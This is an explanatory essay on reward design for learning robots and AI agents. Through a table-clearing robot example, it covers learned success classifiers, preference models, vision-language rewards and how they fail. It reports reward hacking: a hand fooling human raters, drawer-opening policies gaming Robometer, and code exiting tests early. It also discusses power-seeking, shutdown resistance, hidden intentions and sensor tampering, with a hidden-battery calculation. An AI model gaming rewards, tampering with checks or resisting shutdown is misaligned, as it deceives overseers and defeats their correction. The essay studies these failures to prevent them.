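A robot in training can reach situations unlike any in the labelled set, and the classifier will wrongly label some of them as successes. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, only a set of failures covering every possible situation would rule this out in advance. Nobody can photograph every possible uncleared table, so the paper's method asks a person for more labels while the robot trains.

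*SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, supports an automatic alternative called VICE. After each round of training, VICE adds every state the robot visited to the classifier's training set as a failure, then refits the classifier. If the robot discovers that the classifier accepts a napkin over the plates as a cleared table, the next classifier is trained on pictures of the napkin labelled "not cleared".

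The drawback is that genuine successes also get labeled as failures. Suppose half the training images are a person's pictures of cleared tables, and the other half come from a robot that now clears the table every time. The two halves look the same but have opposite labels, so the classifier's output for a cleared table falls to about 0.5. A cleared table still scores higher than anything else, but it no longer passes a threshold of 0.85.

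### Rewards from demonstrations

A video of someone clearing a table contains more information than a label, because it shows the steps along the way. The simplest way to use the video is to reward a robot for making its camera image resemble the last frame. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, explain that this works poorly because the comparison doesn't identify which parts of the image matter. A change in the lighting can count as much as the removal of a plate.

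An early method used features from a network trained to classify ordinary photographs. It automatically split each demonstration into steps so that the frames within a step resembled one another, then trained a classifier for each step on 11 to 19 short videos. A real robot used the resulting reward to learn to open a door, even though the person in the demonstration had used their own hand.

Newer reward models mostly learn to estimate progress. If a demonstration has T frames, the program labels frame t with t/T, so the middle frame counts as half finished. These labels need no human effort, but they assume the task advances at a steady rate. If the demonstrator spends the first half of a table-clearing video looking for a tray, the model learns to rate an untouched table as half cleared.

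Successful demonstrations also contain no failures, so developers create some. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) plays part of a video backwards, so that a plate appears to return to the table, and lowers the progress label to match. *RoboReward* keeps the video and changes the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot. It also cuts successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, the average error of *RoboReward*'s smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

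### Preference models

People often find it easier to compare two attempts than to score one. The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards the model currently assigns to two attempts, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose the robot stacks the plates quickly but roughly in attempt A, which has a score of 2, and more gently in attempt B, which has a score of 1. The model then predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A, but the person chooses B. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the prediction error, 0.73. With a learning rate of 0.5, A falls to about 1.63 and B rises to about 1.37. The predicted chance of preferring A drops to 57%, and further comparisons like this one would reverse the order.

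The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This can cause trouble when the model scores individual steps and runs vary in length. If training on comparisons between clips of equal length leaves the model with an extra 0.1 on every step, a robot can collect 100 extra points by prolonging a run by 1,000 steps. The designer therefore has to set the zero point another way.

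Liang and colleagues do this by training one model on both progress labels and comparisons. Their program generates the comparisons itself, for example by ranking a demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task. They scored how well the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in scenes it had not seen, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. The model scored 0.31 when trained on progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well.

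A preference model can still reward the wrong behavior. In a manipulation experiment in *What Matters to You?* (2023), the policy scored highly on the learned reward after 350 epochs of training, while its true success rate was close to zero. The people making the comparisons can also be fooled. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was trained on human comparisons to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

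### Rewards from vision-language models

*TOPReward* (2026) uses a pretrained vision-language model with no further training. The method prompts the model with a video and a question about whether the robot has completed the task, then uses the probability the model assigns to the answer as the reward. On 279 attempts, it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time with a 32-billion-parameter model and 93.9% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter one. Robometer, which Liang and colleagues trained for this purpose, did so 93.0% of the time.

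Liang and colleagues found the opposite in their own ranking test, where the same untrained method scored 0.13 and Robometer scored 0.64. The two tests used different robots, and the second also required the model to place mediocre attempts correctly. Each test was won by a method from the group that ran it. The robot experiments in *TOPReward* are too small to settle the disagreement. With ten trials per task, imitation learning weighted by the method's scores earned 3 points out of 10 for putting a toy car in a box, and ordinary imitation earned 2.

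The wording of the task becomes part of the reward function. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how paraphrasing an instruction can change the reward for the same video. The designer of the table robot should therefore freeze the instruction along with the model and check that "clear the table" and "take the dishes off the table" produce similar scores.

### Results on real robots

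Two sets of experiments from 2026 compared learned rewards by training real robot arms with them. In both, a pretrained policy attempted the task, and reinforcement learning then improved the policy. *RoboReward* scored each attempt once, at the end. Liang and colleagues scored every frame and used the reward model to detect when the robot had finished, so people only had to reset the scene. Every success rate comes from 20 trials.

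| Task | Source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey | Person | 5% | 75% |
| | RoboReward 8B | 5% | 50% |
| | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 5% | 10% |
| Open a drawer | Person | 10% | 90% |
| | RoboReward 8B | 10% | 80% |
| | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Put a bowl from a dish rack on the table | Robometer | 20% | 85% |
| | RoboReward 4B | 20% | 55% |
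| Put corn in a pot, then the lid on | Robometer | 20% | 70% |
| | RoboReward 4B | 20% | 20% |

The bowl task took less than 45 minutes of training. With only 20 trials, the 30-point gap between the two models on that task is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

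The most impressive demonstrations of endurance relied on people to judge success. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), people labeled each attempt as a success or failure. The robot lost one point per step until the attempt ended, plus a large penalty if it failed. The penalty keeps the robot from ending a slow attempt early, for example by dropping the cup. A learned value function predicted the number of steps remaining and showed which actions had helped. On the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

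*Beyond Policy Patches* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the running example. Its two-armed robot moved two bowls from a table to a draining basket, passing each from one arm to the other, and succeeded in all 30 trials. Training began with 100 human demonstrations. Small controllers learned the most delicate phases by reinforcement learning, and a single large policy then acquired their skills. This task is far easier than clearing up after a dinner party, and 30 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

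### Rare successes and false rewards

Suppose the cleared-table classifier misjudges 2% of views, whether or not the table is clear, and the table is clear in one view out of 1,000. Out of 100,000 views, 100 show a cleared table, and the classifier accepts 98 of them. It also wrongly accepts 1,998 of the other 99,900. About 95% of the rewards are therefore false, although the classifier is 98% accurate.

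The designer can make the threshold stricter or judge only the final view of each run. The last row of the table assumes 1,000 runs, of which 200 succeed.

| Design | True rewards | False rewards | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every view, 2% error | 98 | 1,998 | 95% |
| Every view, accepting 60% of cleared tables and 0.01% of others | 60 | 10 | 14% |
| Final view only, 2% error | 196 | 16 | 8% |

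Judging the final view helps mainly because success is more common in final views. If only 1% of runs succeeded, about two thirds of the rewards would again be false.

A classifier makes the same mistake every time it sees the same picture, so its errors don't average out as random errors do when a network learns from a crude detector's labels. Suppose it gives false alarms when the jug hides the last plate, which at first happens by accident in 2% of views. The robot then learns that moving the jug in front of a plate earns the full reward with much less work, and soon it does so in every run. The classifier's weights haven't changed, but its error rate on the views the robot now produces is close to 100%.

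### When success and failure rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a case where this kind of exploitation did not show up as a falling success rate. They trained simulated robot policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer as the reward, and then ran the policies on a real arm. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's exact record of which drawer had moved. Each row covers 120 trials on the real arm.

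| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer opened, task failed |
|---|---|---|
| None, starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Simulator's exact record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise and assumed the reward was working. In simulation, RoboReward 8B had the same effect as Robometer.

Checking the reward model's overall accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, which are easy to score low. When the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer ranked the success higher only 54% of the time, close to chance. *RoboReward* reports a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies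 trained on it. The two findings are compatible because a model can be accurate on average and still misjudge the kind of failure that training makes more common.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result. When training maximises reward r but also penalises moving far from the starting policy, the best new policy changes the frequency of each outcome according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(r/β)

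where β is the strength of the penalty. An outcome becomes more common under gentle training if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. In the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures.

The formula roughly fits the measured results. The starting policy succeeded in 17% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. If every attempt received the average score for its type and β were 0.5, the formula would give 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers. After training, the measured figures were about 27% and 25%. Both outcomes became more common as fewer attempts achieved nothing.

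The designer can apply the rule before any training. For the table robot, the designer would run the starting policy 200 times and have a person sort the videos into cleared tables, plausible-looking failures (such as dishes moved to a chair) and everything else. If the plausible-looking failures score above the average of all runs, training will probably make them more common. Some tasks need a narrower comparison. When Luo and colleagues had a robot stack one of two cubes, choosing the wrong cube mainly replaced choosing the right one, so they compared the scores for those two outcomes. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, including seven where they had made the prediction in advance. In one stacking arrangement, it correctly predicted an increase in wrong-cube stacks, which rose from 20% to 69%.

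The check can only find failures that the starting policy already produces. If the robot has never dropped a napkin over the plates, the sample will contain no video of that trick, so the designer still needs to watch which behaviors earn rewards during training.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for simulated training. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, renders the pictures again and scores the new ones. A robot that opened the wrong drawer therefore gets no credit. On the real arm, policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%. The fix wouldn't stop the table robot from moving dishes to a chair, because the instruction mentions the dishes.

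### Fixed checkers and learned judges

Some tasks have a result that a short program can check. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train its language model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) on mathematics and programming. One program compared the model's final answer with the known solution, and another ran its code against tests. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models here because it found that they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have required more computation and made the process more complex.

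No such program can decide whether an essay is helpful, so DeepSeek used learned preference models for general requests. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, it used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

*R³* (2026) trains a model to give a robot its next instruction, using a hard-wired reward in one setting and a learned one in another. For packing groceries, the model earns a point only if its instruction matches the reference exactly. For pushing objects around a table, a vision-language model judges whether the instruction matches the reference. The exact-match reward is hard to fool, but it gives no credit for "place the tin in the bag" when the reference is "put the tin in the bag".

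Huang and colleagues found the same trade-off in mathematics in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025). Rule-based checkers often rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. Learned checkers recognised more of these answers, but models in training found text patterns that the learned checkers wrongly accepted.

Fixed checkers also have loopholes. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. Its code sometimes made the program exit with a "success" signal before all the tests had run, and sometimes caused the tests to be skipped. The checker worked as written, but passing it no longer meant that the code worked.

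Once engineers notice that a program can pass a fixed checker by exiting early, they can read the checker's code and close the gap. A learned judge has no line of code to correct, and retraining it on one kind of mistake may leave similar ones in place or create new ones. For the table robot, scales under the table would be a fixed checker. Napkins and badly placed jugs wouldn't affect the result, but a robot that pushed the plates onto the floor would pass. It would also pass a check by a camera aimed at the tabletop, so requiring both checks to agree wouldn't catch this failure. Counting the plates in the dishwasher would be a better additional check.

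### Hard-wiring a recogniser of happiness

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a much more ambitious learned reward in *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001). Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the trained recogniser into more intelligent machines as the source of their reward. The designer of the cleared-table reward also trains a recogniser, freezes it and then uses it to train an agent.

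Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). If the recogniser learns from pictures of smiling people, a powerful machine might find that tiny molecular smiley faces also produce the maximum reward, and fill the galaxy with them. The training pictures would fit both "happy people" and "things shaped like a smile", because the two always appear together in ordinary photographs.

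Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligent machine, engineers will also be able to build recognisers more accurate than people, and these would not mistake a molecular smiley for a human being. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that the labels don't determine how to classify cases unlike the training examples. The machine may be able to tell that the smileys aren't people, but this makes no difference if its reward counts them.

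Hibbard has a point about the smileys, since current vision models would have no trouble with that example. But his reply depends on accuracy in familiar situations, and a reward-maximising machine has an incentive to create unfamiliar ones. The drawer-opening robots show the problem on a small scale. Robometer recognised an opening drawer but did not reliably tell which drawer the instruction meant, so the robots learned to earn reward by opening the wrong one.

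LeCun's proposed architecture for autonomous machine intelligence includes a fixed module that is supposed to reward the machine for things like company, praise and the joy of people nearby, but LeCun doesn't specify how to build it. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes guesses that people would label frames from the robot's video with answers to five questions, such as whether a nearby human is experiencing joy or is in pain. Engineers would then train a network to predict a weighted average of the answers, freeze it and add its output to the other built-in rewards.

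He imagines a machine that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin while they thank it. The machine could get the highest score on all five questions. Even Hibbard's perfectly accurate recogniser would not solve this problem, because the people might really be feeling joy, and the mistake would be in the choice of questions.

Byrnes then distinguishes two ways the machine could generalise badly. First, the frozen network could misjudge a scene unlike its training frames. For example, the machine might learn that films of happy people raise its score, start making its own, and find that certain odd textures raise the score even further. Second, the critic (the learned value function) may badly overrate a plan unlike anything the machine has tried.

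As with any learned reward, experience can correct the second failure but not the first. Suppose the table robot pulls off the tablecloth with everything on it. If the reward model gives the broken plates a low score, the robot's estimate for that plan falls, and only one set of dishes is lost. If the reward model gives them a high score, the robot will do the same thing again. Byrnes is mainly worried about machines powerful enough that a single attempt at a bad plan could do irreversible harm, and for them the critic's errors matter as much as the reward's.

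He also points out that searching for good plans tends to select such errors. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 3.2. With a million plans, it will appear to be worth about 4.9, although it is still worth 0.

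## Combining the two kinds of reward and retiring the early ones

The table robot now has four rewards. Three come from fixed sensors: the battery drive, the penalty for hard knocks, and a small reward for holding things, which led the robot to collect pictures of objects it can grip. The fourth is the learned reward for a cleared table. The designer has to combine all four into one number, and some of the early rewards do harm if they are kept.

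### Four ways to combine rewards

The simplest method is a weighted sum:

R = R(battery) + R(knocks) + w₁R(grip) + w₂R(table)

Adding the two rewards with fixed weights takes one line of code, and the value function never has to adjust to a changing reward function. But the early rewards can keep drawing the robot away from the task. Suppose both weights are 1, and the robot earns 0.05 for every step it holds something and 1 for every cleared table. With γ at 0.99, holding a spoon forever gives a discounted return of 5. Clearing a table every 100 steps gives about 0.58, plus about 2.5 if the robot is holding a dish half the time, for a total of about 3.08, so the robot earns more by holding the spoon.

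The designer could instead shift the weights over time. If λ rises from 0 to 1, the grip reward gets the weight 1 − λ and the table reward gets λ. Holding the spoon is then worth 5(1 − λ), and clearing tables is worth 0.58λ + 2.5(1 − λ). Clearing tables is worth more only when λ exceeds about 0.81. If the designer raises λ steadily over 100 days, the best policy is to hold the spoon for about 81 days and then switch abruptly to clearing tables. The slow schedule does help the value function keep its predictions close to the current reward.

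A switch keeps the learned reward out of training until it passes a test, so a poor classifier can't influence the robot before then. The designer also knows when to save a copy of the policy. But the value function suddenly becomes outdated at the switch, because it still predicts 5 points for holding the spoon. Using a separate value function for each reward avoids most of this problem, because the designer can set the weight on the grip values to zero.

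Hard-wired signals can also act as limits. The robot might maximise the table reward while keeping its charge above 20% and its contact force below 60 newtons. Clearing more tables could not make up for breaking a window, so the designer wouldn't need to decide how many tables a window is worth. Limits work better as a later replacement for penalties, because the robot can't predict the results of its actions early in training.

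A mixture makes sense for this robot. The designer can switch off the grip reward, keep the battery drive and eventually replace most of the knock penalty with a limit.

### A switch-over for the robot

Before the switch, the designer runs the table classifier without sending its scores to the learning algorithm. A person watches 200 runs and checks the scores. The classifier passes if at least 95% of its rewards go to real successes and if failures that look like successes, such as dishes on a chair, score below the average run.

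The designer then saves the policy and the value functions, sets the grip weight to 0 and the table weight to 1, and leaves the other rewards unchanged. Every week, a person watches another 200 randomly chosen runs. The table shows the starting point and three invented outcomes two weeks later.

| Situation | Runs the classifier rewards | Runs that really clear the table |
|---|---|---|
| At the switch | 20% | 19% |
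| Later, classifier was ready | 45% | 43% |
| Later, switch came too early | 60% | 12% |
| Later, too early but harder to notice | 60% | 30% |

The warning sign is a widening gap between the two columns. In the third row, the learned reward triples while real success falls. In the last row, real success rises too, as it did when robots learned to open the wrong drawer.

If the gap widens, the designer restores the saved copies and the old reward, and adds the misjudged runs to the classifier's training data. The classifier must then pass the test again on fresh runs.

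### Learning a caregiver's reward

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, tested a switch of this kind in simulation. They wanted to explain why children keep behaving as their parents taught them when no parent is there to praise them. Their learner receives a social reward from a caregiver and trains a neural network to predict it from the current state and action. When the caregiver leaves, the network's prediction takes the place of the missing reward:

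U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the network's prediction. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards.

The learner moved around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and the caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 when the learner reached the square. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps each.

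An agent without the prediction network soon stopped reaching the square, because moving forward still carried a penalty, turning on the spot did not, and nothing rewarded the trip any more. The agent with the network kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then trained agents on grids with one obstacle and tested them on grids with five. They compared three versions:

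- a frozen agent that stopped learning when the caregiver left
- an agent that went on learning from its internal reward
- an "oracle" that went on learning from the caregiver's true reward

The second agent did significantly better than the frozen one and not significantly worse than the oracle. With only ten runs of each, the experiment could have missed a modest gap between the second agent and the oracle. Still, the result suggests a reason to learn a reward as well as a policy. The reward network only has to recognise success, while the policy has to find a whole route, so the reward network can work in a new layout before the policy does.

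They also deliberately switched too early, training the network on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose but it reached fewer squares, because it had learned to move in loops that the network wrongly rewarded. Elsewhere they report that each doubling of the data cut the network's error about tenfold. If that trend held throughout, training on a twelfth of the data would make the error nearly 4,000 times larger.

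In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached the square. A boulder blocked that player's path, and only the learner could move it. The learner with the network kept helping after the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, but the ordinary agent stopped.

These tasks are much easier than the table robot's. The caregiver never makes a mistake, and the program tells the learner whether the caregiver is present. The caregiver rewards only the final result. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that if the caregiver praised the learner for moving the boulder, the learner would treat moving boulders as the goal.

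They also propose that the learner should switch when the downsides of one more piece of feedback would outweigh its benefit. They admit that a single learner can hardly estimate this benefit, though a culture that raises many learners could find a good average. A robot maker could do something similar by comparing robots that switched at different times.

### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

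Yann LeCun's 2022 design for autonomous machines keeps the hard-wired rewards permanently. Its "intrinsic cost" module computes one number for the machine's current discomfort, and the machine acts to keep this number low over the long run. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms that penalize excessive force, dangerous heat, high power consumption and low energy reserves. A legged robot might also have a term that rewards standing up.

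A second module, the trainable critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so it acts as the value function. The machine's world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the two modules score those results. A third module, the configurator, prepares the others for the current task and can adjust the intrinsic cost to produce different behaviour at different times. In the table robot, it might give the battery more weight at night and the dishes more weight after dinner.

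LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must not learn or accept outside changes, because otherwise the machine's behaviour could collapse or drift. But if the configurator learns and can turn the pain term down to zero, pain may stop affecting behaviour even though the code for that term is fixed. The designer could prevent this by setting a minimum weight above zero for each protective term.

A commenter on *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the cost module's immutability is a matter of degree, because engineers will replace the module between versions, so in effect it learns very slowly. The commenter would also slow the world model's learning, so that people and safety checks can keep up with the machine's changing concepts.

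In the essay itself, Byrnes objects to the combination of drives. Some of LeCun's terms protect the machine, and others are supposed to make it kind. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect kindness to prevail when the two conflict, and points out that in people it often doesn't. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to write the terms for kindness.

### Silver and Sutton's steerable reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a reward that users can adjust. They expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, and they want the rewards to come from measured consequences, which they call "grounded" signals. A fitness assistant could use heart rate, sleep and steps, and a language tutor could use exam results. A person's report that a cake tasted good also counts as grounded, because the person has eaten it.

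They contrast this with an expert who approves a recipe without baking it. An agent that learns from such judgements can't discover methods that the expert undervalues.

No single signal suits every user, so a neural network would choose signals and combine them into a reward, using the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input. If the table robot's owner asks for a tidy kitchen, the network might reward the number of plates in the dishwasher and penalise broken ones. If the owner then complains about clattering at night, training would add a penalty for noise.

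The process has two levels. The agent learns from the combined signals, while the user's satisfaction determines how those signals are combined. Satisfaction corresponds to the fitness measure in the optimal reward framework. The signals are hard-wired, and the choice among them is learned.

Silver and Sutton argue that letting people's concern change a machine's reward could improve safety. In their example, a machine begins to make too many paperclips, and people's concern changes its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

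A 2026 blog post, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, criticizes them for not explaining which signal should take priority when two conflict. Byrnes (2025) makes a more basic objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A fitness agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and a more powerful agent could force the user to exercise or to report satisfaction.

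He interprets the two-level process as a search for good weights on perhaps 100 signals, and he calls the space of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every set of weights would make a powerful agent dangerous, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help.

Byrnes accepts that trial and error works well today, because engineers can switch off an agent that misbehaves and change its reward. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions. His objection therefore matters little for a table robot that can't threaten anyone, but it is serious for the superhuman agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

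Silver addressed part of this on a DeepMind podcast quoted by Byrnes. He said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and adapt, but that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much more research was needed. Byrnes replies that distress is another signal an agent could manipulate. Sutton asked in a talk why people assume that AIs that don't yet exist will refuse to cooperate. Byrnes answers that Sutton, in his own chapter, predicts the behaviour of future AIs from their algorithms, so people can reason about the AIs' motives in the same way.

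In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says that in reinforcement learning the right thing to do is whatever brings reward. By that standard, the agent with the paint shaker acted correctly, so the designer still has to find a reward that favors good behavior.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable systems. Byrnes agrees that developers will correct obvious cheating, as they correct other faults, but he worries about cheating they can't see.

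### Retiring curiosity

Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive may be essential for training, though perhaps only at the beginning. It can also make a capable machine harder to control. In his essay on LeCun's design, he argues that a curious AI might seek power because people could fail to give it enough interesting things to do.

How easily the designer can retire a curiosity reward depends on its formula. If the reward equals the robot's prediction error, it never runs out for a robot watching television static, which is impossible to predict. If the reward is instead the reduction in that error, it disappears when the robot's predictions stop improving. A robot that starts with an error of 1 can earn at most 1 point this way, however long it runs.

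The second kind of reward mostly fades without the designer's intervention, and it returns when the robot moves to a new kitchen. This is useful if the new things to learn are in the kitchen, but if they are elsewhere, such as in a neighbour's flat, the designer may prefer to set this reward's weight to zero.

Before retiring the curiosity reward, the designer can train two copies of the robot, one with the reward and one without, and count the tables each clears. Some agents will still need the curiosity reward, as the worm-hunting agent needed its reward for neglected actions.

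### Whether hunger and pain make a machine seek power

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation and gain resources, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the need to stay in operation by saying that you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead. Byrnes applies instrumental convergence to the drives in LeCun's design. A machine that avoids hunger, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to take control of its own power supply. A machine that avoids pain has a reason to control anyone who might hurt it.

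One reply is that a battery drive is bounded and can be satisfied. With the squared drive and a setpoint of 10, an empty battery has a drive of 100. Under the drive-reduction reward, a fully charged robot that goes flat loses at most 100 points, however long it stays flat. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that its owner will cut off the power for good, it expects to lose about 1 point.

Suppose a hidden spare battery lowers that chance to 0.1%. The robot gains 0.9 points by hiding it. A second spare lowers the chance to 0.01%, which gains the robot only another 0.09 points. If hiding a battery takes time and effort worth 0.5 points, the robot will hide one and stop. A robot that earned a point for every unit of stored charge would have no such reason to stop.

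Under this reply, the robot therefore still seeks some power, but only a limited amount. A more capable robot might lose only 0.05 points by hiding a battery, and then hiding a second one would be worthwhile too. A hard limit could be worse than a drive. If the robot must never let its charge fall below 20%, and it can plan far ahead, then even a tiny reduction in the risk of falling below that level justifies giving up any number of cleared tables.

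Resistance to shutdown depends more on the other rewards. For a fully charged robot with only one reward, the table compares the returns from carrying on and from an immediate switch-off. It assumes the program records no rewards after the switch-off.

| The robot's only reward | Carrying on | Switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| Battery drive | 0 at best | 0 |
| Knock penalty | 0 at best | 0 |
| 1 point per cleared table, every 100 steps | About 0.58 | 0 |

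Only the task reward gives the robot a reason to avoid the switch. This supports Byrnes's answer to people who would simply remove hunger and pain. He says that many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, lead to the same problem.

The battery drive can still matter in two cases. At level 4, the robot has a reason to delay a switch-off until it has recharged. The second case arises if the designer set the drive to its maximum whenever a run ends, to discourage falls down the stairs. A fully charged robot would then lose 100 points when switched off, unless the program makes an exception for the owner's switch.

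Another version of the reply applies a bounded formula to everything the machine values. The commenter on *Reward Function Design* who wants risk-averse AI systems recommends the standard formula for constant aversion to risk,

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the amount the machine gains and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. However large w becomes, u never exceeds 1. Suppose α is 1, and the machine has a 90% chance of seizing enormous wealth and a 10% chance of ending up with nothing. The attempt has an expected u of about 0.9, so a guaranteed payment of 2.4 is enough to make cooperation better. If the chance of success is 99%, the payment has to exceed 4.6. No payment is enough if success is certain. The formula discourages gambles, but it offers less protection against a machine that can take power safely, or in small steps like the hidden battery.

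Byrnes also considers short-term goals, such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour. These would reduce the agent's incentive to gain power, but it could no longer make good long-term plans. He rejects the suggestion that people could just treat their machines well. A person without compassion may return kindness only while it benefits them, and he expects the same of a machine that has hunger and pain but no built-in concern for others.

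His own sketch scores each plan on whether it achieves the goal and whether people stay in control while the plan runs, then combines the two scores. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he discusses the danger that desires about outcomes will eventually overwhelm desires about how to behave.

All these arguments about power depend on the robot's ability to plan. A table robot that hasn't learned that its owner's mood and its electricity supply are connected won't behave as they predict. Its designer could also replace the battery reward with a fixed controller that sends the robot to its dock at 20% charge. Another commenter on *Reward Function Design* notes that the spinal cord controls muscle force and position with feedback loops of this kind. The robot would still need power to earn its task reward, but it would have one less reason to secure a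 supply.

### Tampering with the gauge or the reward program

A robot can also raise its reward by interfering with the measurement. Suppose it bumps a loose wire and the gauge jumps from 4 to 10. Under the drive-reduction formula, it gets 36 points, the same as for a full charge. If the reading then stays at 10, the robot gets no more points and its battery eventually runs out. If it moves the wire back and forth, it loses 36 points each time the reading drops back to 4, which cancels the gain from the next rise. If only rises were rewarded, it would keep gaining 36 points each time the reading returned to 10.

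The agent has more to gain from fooling the table classifier, especially if the classifier gives a point for every step on which the table looks clear. Covering the camera with a photograph of a bare table would then earn a discounted total of 100 points with γ at 0.99.

The designer can check one sensor against another. If the gauge shows a full battery but the charging circuit has delivered no current, the program can withhold the reward and alert the owner. The reward code can also run on a separate processor that the learning program can't write to. LeCun's ban on outside changes has the same purpose, but it protects only the program. A capable agent could still cause false sensor readings or pressure someone allowed to change the code.

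An agent doesn't always want to tamper with its reward, because it chooses plans by their predicted value. Byrnes compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug, despite the strong reward it would bring, because they have never taken it and don't want to become addicts. Some people even change their own reward. For example, some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

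This helps the alcoholic, but a robot's designer may not want an agent that edits its own reward to match its current values. If those values are wrong, the edit removes the signal that could have corrected them.

### When to stop learning values

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning that updates an agent's beliefs about the world from learning that uses the reward to update its desires. Too much of the second kind, which he calls over-sculpting, fits the agent's desires to every error in the reward function. Too little, which he calls under-sculpting, leaves them dependent on the accidents of its early experience.

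The trick of hiding the last plate behind the jug shows how quickly over-sculpting can happen. Suppose an honest run takes 100 steps and the trick takes 10. With γ at 0.99, the honest run is worth about 0.37 and the trick about 0.90. If the robot starts with an estimate of 0.1 for the trick and learns at a rate of 0.5, one accidental success raises that estimate to 0.5, so the robot already prefers the trick to an honest run.

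If the designer had stopped value learning the day before, the robot would have gone on clearing tables honestly, but it would also have kept every other mistake in its values. It couldn't have learned that the dishwasher door no longer hits its arm, or formed a sensible preference about a new kind of dish. Byrnes considers a complete stop too crude for this reason, and says a capable agent must at least keep learning how the world works.

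In a more extreme form of under-sculpting, developers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside a trained network and make it a permanent, very strong desire. Byrnes once outlined such a plan but has since become more pessimistic about it. The agent would have to decide what the concept means in situations that no human has ever faced, with no reward to correct it.

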